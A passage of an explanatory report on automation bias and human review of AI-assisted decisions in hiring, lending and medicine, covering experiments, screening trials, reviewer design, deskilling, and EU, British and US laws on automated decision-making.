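| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The participants showed no clear racial preference when they chose without the AI, so they could have corrected its bias by choosing the same way with it. They resisted the AI a little when its bias was total, but hardly at all when the bias was moderate, which is more realistic.

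People who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were less influenced by them, but their chance of favoring white candidates for a better-paid job still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Previous hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring made no detectable difference.

Taking an implicit association test before screening the CVs was associated with a 13% rise in choices that went against racial stereotypes. In this timed sorting task, which some companies use in bias training, people link racial groups with high or low status. None of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so the test is worth studying further but is not yet an established remedy.

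All but one of the candidates in each trial were equally qualified, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and participants saw too few vacancies to have much chance of noticing the bias. The experiment doesn't show whether people would follow an AI towards a clearly worse candidate. But the participants were not reading very closely. In 15% of the original trials they picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, and the researchers excluded those trials.

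### Professionals in hiring and lending

Real recruiters and bankers deferred to the AI much less, but the bias still affected their choices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between the two in each pair. The applicants were real people who had done an arithmetic task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

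Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favored men and Germans. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals slightly favored women when they worked without AI, but favored men when they used the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender gap but left a bias by nationality. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They missed most of the benefit of the advice, and most of them would have earned more by following either AI completely.

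The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports a comparable experiment on savings, in which participants chose between two providers of a fund savings plan, one of which was always cheaper. They decided alone or with advice from a chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human adviser, and the researchers made the advice either correct or biased. Correct AI advice helped considerably, and biased advice strongly steered people towards the wrong choice.

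These participants were choosing a product for themselves, which is simpler than checking an agent's plan for $30,000. No experiment seems to have tested how often savers catch a bad order when their AI agent asks them to approve it.

### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

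Doctors given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

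The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without help. Models newer than GPT-4o make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make doctors better at spotting the ones that remain.

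Warnings can help reviewers judge an AI system's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The traffic light can warn only of errors that the other models detect, and planted errors may be easier to detect than errors that models make on their own.

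Doctors don't always copy the AI. In a trial at real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who hadn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

### Where people and AI did better together

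The best evidence for dividing work between doctors and AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women, an AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, after a normal result, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). Radiologists' reading work fell by 44% with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

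Radiologists did badly in Dratsch's experiment and well in this trial, probably because the real AI was wrong much less often and its risk score directed the extra reader to the images where a further reading was most useful. At least one radiologist still read every image, so the trial doesn't support having AI read images without a radiologist.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes.

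AI has also helped doctors with diagnosis, but doctors using it did not score higher than the AI alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 American doctors on written cases. Some used a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs and criticized both. Doctors without AI scored 75%. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

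Doctors in this trial could not contribute anything that the AI lacked, because somebody had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts. A doctor with a real patient has to find those facts, so the trial doesn't show that a hospital can leave the doctor out.

### What a reviewer needs

People are less likely to be misled by bad AI advice if they form their own judgment before seeing it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with trainee teachers in China. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own judgment first had nearly twice the odds of answering correctly as those who had seen the advice first. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance.

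*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* reports that clinicians tended to stick to their initial diagnoses after seeing the AI's suggestions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, presumably because the AI was usually right.

Whether a reviewer should judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose that judging first makes her reject 15 more of every 100 bad recommendations, but also three more of every 100 good ones. She then makes fewer mistakes overall only if the AI is wrong more than one time in six. If accepting a bad recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, judging first reduces the total harm if the AI is wrong more than about one time in 50.

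The AI's judgment must also be independent. Everett and colleagues found that in a sample of cases, the AI's list included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor entered them first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. A doctor who enters her diagnoses first may therefore mistake the AI's repetition of them for confirmation.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI had answered 76 of them wrong. Showing people the two answers the AI rated most likely raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions it had got right, but made no significant difference on the others. A system that escalates a case because its confidence is low should probably withhold its best guess until the reviewer has made her own.

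A reviewer's independent judgment is of little use without the evidence. Doctronic's reviewers in Utah had only the information its AI had gathered, and a recruiter who sees only scores can't tell that the software has misread a CV.

Reading the evidence takes time. The doctors in Everett's trial spent ten to twelve minutes on each case. Even at one minute per application, a recruiter with 900 applications needs 15 hours. If her employer allows an afternoon, she will have to trust the ranking for most of the applications.

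Reviewers also need permission to disagree with the AI. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Requiring an explanation only for disagreement gives tired reviewers a reason to approve the AI's decision.

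Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. The European professionals complained that they got no such feedback. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, which could reveal patterns that no single decision shows, such as a recruiter nearly always following the AI's preference for white candidates.

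An approval rate is a poor measure of how many errors a reviewer catches. If the AI is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer has an approval rate of 97%, and one who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes planting errors, which would distinguish the two reviewers much faster, provided that someone removes the errors before they take effect.

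### Whether a weak reviewer is better than none

A reviewer who catches only one mistake in five still spares some people harm. Removing her because she is imperfect would be foolish if she rarely overrules good decisions, her time costs little, and everything else stays the same.

Adding a human reviewer can lead others to accept more risk. Suppose a clinic would let an AI prescribe alone only if it made at most 10 mistakes in 1,000 prescriptions. With a doctor approving each prescription, the clinic accepts an AI that makes 30. If the doctor catches half of them, 15 patients get a bad prescription instead of 10, because the clinic overestimated how many mistakes she would catch.

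Nominal approval can also shift blame to the reviewer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can keep formal authority over a decision while the system redistributes attention, confidence and responsibility. The doctor who approved those 15 prescriptions signed each one, even if the clinic gave her only 20 seconds to review it. The company that chose the threshold and the manager who set the workload can both use her signature to argue that she was responsible.

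*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for real control. The system's behavior must respond to the human's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A recruiter who can reject anyone on a shortlist of twenty has some control over those applicants, but she meets neither condition for the 880 she never saw. It therefore makes little sense to hold her responsible for their exclusion.

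The blame argument supports giving reviewers real control, or holding the people who designed the process responsible, rather than removing a reviewer who catches mistakes. But a company that won't pay for a proper review would be more honest if it said that the machine decides and accepted liability for it, as Digital Diagnostics does for its eye test. Utah's later review phases, which drop prior approval, at least make it clearer who or what is deciding.

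### Loss of skill

Someone who stops practicing a task may become worse at checking it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of experienced doctors who had started using such a system. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they started using it, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterward.

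That study was observational, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, may explain part of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

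| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group got significantly worse. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their results were about the same as at the start, once adjusted for differences between patients. A fall as large as the one in Poland is just outside the Norwegian study's margin of error, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

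Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation for the disagreement. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may pay less attention when they are used to AI help, then recover after they stop using it. If so, the danger is greatest for someone who uses AI most days and has to work without it when it fails.

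AI may help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but they studied only six doctors.

In all three studies, the doctors still did the whole examination. A doctor who only approves prescriptions, or a recruiter who only reads shortlists, gets much less practice at making the original decision. Nobody seems to have measured how their judgment changes over several years. Employers and clinics could help keep reviewers in practice by having them decide a random share of cases before seeing the AI's answer. This would also show how often they and the AI disagree.

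## What the law says about decisions made without a person

A person's rights after an automated decision often depend on whether a human took part in it. So a reviewer who approves everything can deprive a rejected applicant of some of her rights, as well as missing the software's mistakes. Several of the main rules changed in 2026, and others don't apply until 2027 or later.

In one example, an applicant for the warehouse manager's job gets a CV score of 58, below the employer's cut-off of 65, and the employer's software emails her a rejection that night. In another, a bank's software stops a customer's automatic rent payment of €900, and her landlord charges her €40 for paying late.

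### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by scoring their CV. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so Article 22 covers rejecting an applicant this way.

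Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that European regulators treat Article 22 as a ban on leaving significant decisions to software, so it protects people even if they never object. A company may leave such a decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents.

An employer would probably rely on the contract exception. The regulators accepted in their 2017 guidelines that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. With 900 applications the argument is much weaker, because a recruiter could look at each one for a minute and finish in two days. Consent is a poor alternative, since an applicant who fears losing her chance at the job can't freely refuse.

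An employer that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the applicant have a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell her that it uses automated decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to her. A company that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court.

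The court suggested that a company could explain how the result would have changed with different personal data. For a CV score, the employer could add two years of stock-control experience to the applicant's CV and score it again. It would have to score both versions several times, because a single pair of scores might differ by chance. The applicant would learn more from this than from reasons that a language model writes afterwards.

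### The SCHUFA judgment and CV scores

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. After a lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ, SCHUFA disclosed the score but would not reveal how it had weighted the data. The dispute led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), which was the Court of Justice's first interpretation of Article 22, according to *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

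SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The court rejected this argument, National Law Review reports, and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, OQ would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain the score.

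The applicant with a score of 58 hardly needs this judgment, because the employer's software rejected her with nobody involved. It matters more if a recruiter clicks "reject" for everyone below 65, because the score then determines every result even though a person formally makes the decision. The same argument applies to a recruiter who reads only the top twenty of 900 applications, but it would not apply to one who opened all 900 and regularly interviewed people with low scores.

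The SCHUFA case was about credit, but the court's reasoning also fits a score that determines who gets an employment contract. However, SCHUFA builds scores from its own records, while a hiring vendor often processes CVs on the employer's instructions. The employer would then normally owe the applicant the Article 22 duties. Workday's defense in the Mobley case, that its customers make the decisions, resembles SCHUFA's failed argument, though the legal test in the US is different.

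### What enforcement has achieved

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. Uber's software had suspended accounts for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently closed accounts for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by the French regulator CNIL. The Dutch authority found that no human had intervened. Uber will appeal and says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

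The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be expensive. But it stems from a French complaint made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and it doesn't compensate them. To get compensation, they would have to bring their own claims under a separate article of the GDPR and prove that the breach harmed them.

The applicant would find this difficult too. If the job pays €40,000 a year and all 900 applicants have an equal chance, her lost chance is worth about €44 of the first year's pay. If she can show that she belonged on the twenty-person shortlist, it is worth €2,000. Few people would hire a lawyer for either sum, so regulators have to do most of the enforcement. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for their 2027 joint enforcement action.

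### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

A company can avoid the restrictions on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the decision. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems whether or not a person makes each decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the employer or clinic using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

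Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision in advance. An employer could let software reject applicants while a trained person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. That might satisfy the AI Act but still breach the GDPR, because nobody considered the individual applicant.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them:

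| Use of AI | Does the AI Act treat it as high-risk? | Oversight duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering job applications, evaluating candidates | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Scoring people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Emergency triage, pricing of health insurance | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside certification | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
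| Savings transfers and investment portfolios | Not listed | No date |

The original dates were August 2026 for hiring and credit and August 2027 for medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A vendor could sell a CV scorer in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules for years by avoiding major changes. This may be hard, since vendors such as Talenteria update their products every month and swap one language model for another. If such a swap counts as a significant change in design, the system would lose its exemption.

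Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. A person adversely affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the employer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers decisions a person made with the system's help, which Article 22 often doesn't. The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so an applicant would probably struggle to use the right before then.

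### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change took effect on February 5, 2026, and isn't retroactive. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

An employer in Britain no longer needs one of the three exceptions before it lets software reject applicants. The British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016) says it must inform people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. All of this can happen after the rejection, when the employer may already have filled the job.

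Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health and ethnicity. If software alone makes a significant decision based even partly on such data, the company needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. These limits probably cover DERM, the skin cancer software, when it discharges a patient without a dermatologist. They could also cover a CV score that takes account of an applicant's medical leave.

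The British safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets a demanding test for this. The reviewer should:

- consider the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
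- take into account the data behind the decision

She should do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks don't count, because they miss some people. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens long before it assesses anyone. By this test, the second and third phases of Utah's prescription pilot would be solely automated, because doctors would review renewals only after the fact.

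The guidance has limited legal force. Arnold & Porter (2026) report that it was still a draft in August 2026 and that courts will have to take a planned statutory code into account. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define meaningful involvement. These could tighten the test or accept the spot checks that the regulator rejects.

### New York City and Illinois

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. States and cities have passed their own laws, mostly about notice and discrimination.

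New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using some hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify applicants who live in the city.

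The law does not set a minimum result that a tool must reach in its audit. An employer could publish an audit showing that Black applicants advance at 60% of the rate of white applicants and still keep using the tool, although discrimination law might prevent this. The audit also does not cover age or disability, so it would reveal little about the age discrimination claim against Workday.

Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society examined 391 employers and found audits on the websites of 18 and notices on 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because some might not use such a tool or might have decided that theirs falls outside the definition.

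In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency that enforces this law had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcement because an applicant who gets no notice has no reason to suspect that software scored her.

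Illinois relies on discrimination law instead of audits. Since January 1, 2026, an amendment to its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and other employment decisions. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group, and must tell people that they are using AI. The state doesn't give applicants a right to an explanation or a human review, but they can file a charge with the state and eventually sue for damages. New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't give them that option. They would still need evidence that the tool discriminated to win a case in Illinois.

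### California and Colorado from January 2027

California's privacy regulator finalized rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and companies must comply from January 1, 2027, as Rijo reports. The rules apply to larger businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in areas such as employment, lending and health care.

An employer must notify applicants beforehand and, on request, explain the system's logic and how the employer used its output. It must normally let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But the employer can refuse both if the tool only assesses applicants' ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The applicant with a score of 58 might get an explanation but no review. Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that discrimination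 law covers automated systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before its main duties had been tested. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the new act on May 14, 2026. The act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, though a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

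The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" a decision about employment, lending, health care and several other areas. An employer can give advance notice by posting it publicly. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language and explain how to request more information, including the product's name and version. The applicant can correct factual errors in her data but can't require the employer to correct the score itself.

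She can also ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to change the result and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, such as the CV, and must not default to the software's answer. If 5% of the 880 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the employer would need just over seven hours. A large company would find it hard to call that unreasonable, but a small one might argue that it is.

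The act creates no new right to sue. Colorado's attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and less than half of one full-time post for the first year. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and courts would divide the fault between the vendor and the employer. A vendor can't use its contract to pass its share of the liability to the employer.

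### What the rejected applicant gets

Assume that software rejected the applicant and nobody looked at her CV. Her rights would be:

| Law | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the employer relies on a contract or consent | If she proves harm |
| EU, AI Act (from December 2027) | Yes | Yes, on request | No individual right | Not under the act |
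| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request | If she proves harm |
| New York City | Ten business days before | No, only some details about the data | No | Only under discrimination law |
| Illinois | Yes | No | No | For a violation of the Human Rights Act |
| California (from January 2027) | Yes | Yes, on request | Sometimes | Only under discrimination law |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Yes, possibly by public posting | Within 30 days | If commercially reasonable | Only under discrimination law |

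If hiring software breaks down at random and gives an applicant a bad score, discrimination law won't help her. An explanation and a second look at her application are more useful than a right to damages, if they come while the job is still open.

### What the bank customer gets

The customer whose rent was late relies more on payment law than on AI law. Her rights also depend on why the payment failed.

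The ICO's draft guidance distinguishes a system that evaluates someone from one that applies a simple rule set by people, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. By that reasoning, if software declined her payment only because it was larger than her balance, it didn't make a decision about her, so she gets no review under the British rules. If a fraud model studied her behavior and stopped the payment, the system did make a decision. The ICO says a frozen bank account, for example, can be significant. A single late payment might not be significant unless she risked losing her home.

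In the EU and Britain, a bank that refuses a payment must normally tell the customer and, if possible, give the reason. If the bank accepts a payment instruction but fails to carry it out correctly, it must cover the resulting charges and interest. The customer does not have to show how the software worked to get this money back.

US federal law is similar on damages. A bank that fails to make an electronic transfer that a customer properly ordered is generally liable for the losses this causes, unless the account lacked the money. If the customer reports an error, the bank has to investigate and tell her the result, but not whether a fraud model was involved.

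State AI laws add little on savings. The New York and Illinois laws cover employment. California's rules count transferring funds as a financial service, but the state's privacy law exempts most customer data that federal financial privacy law already covers. Colorado's act excludes fraud prevention and routine decisions that don't affect access to a service.

| Place | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Damages |
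|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Britain | If the bank refuses the payment | Usually | If software alone made a significant decision | Charges and interest, if the bank was at fault |
| United States, federal law | Not in every case | After she reports an error | An investigation, not necessarily by a person | Proven losses, if the bank was at fault |
| New York City, Illinois | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
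| California, Colorado | Usually nothing extra | Usually nothing extra | Usually nothing extra | Nothing extra |

All of this assumes that the bank received an instruction. If the customer had asked an AI agent to pay the rent and the agent never sent the instruction, the bank would have done nothing wrong. She would have to seek compensation from the agent's developer, whose terms may exclude liability for the loss.

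### Where a nominal reviewer helps the employer

New York City's law is the easiest to avoid. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid the audit and notice requirements by saying that its recruiter gives the score and her own impression equal weight, even if she nearly always follows the score.

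In the EU and Britain, an applicant keeps her rights over automated decisions even if a human reviewer simply approves whatever the software decides. But she may not realize that those rights apply, because she receives the same email whether a recruiter studied her CV or just clicked to approve the result. The British regulator's review of more than 30 employers found that they often relied on automated hiring tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman. Employers that mistakenly believe a person is deciding won't offer the legal safeguards, and applicants won't know to ask for them.

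California's rules have a similar weakness. They apply only if the technology fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. For an employer to stay outside them, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A reviewer who merely clicks to approve doesn't meet this standard, but the employer is the first to judge whether a reviewer meets it.

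Colorado's act is better on this point because it covers software that affects the outcome by ranking or scoring people, even if a person makes the final choice. An employer therefore can't avoid the act by having a recruiter approve the ranking. Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects applies to both AI recommendations and decisions. The EU AI Act's definition of high-risk hiring software also doesn't depend on whether a person makes the final decision.

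If the recruiter's time costs £20 an hour, spending a minute on each of the 900 applications costs £300. A token review of three seconds each takes 45 minutes and costs £15. The ICO's draft guidance asks organizations to record how a person was involved in each decision. If those records include the time spent, a regulator could spot 900 approvals in 45 minutes without assessing the CVs.
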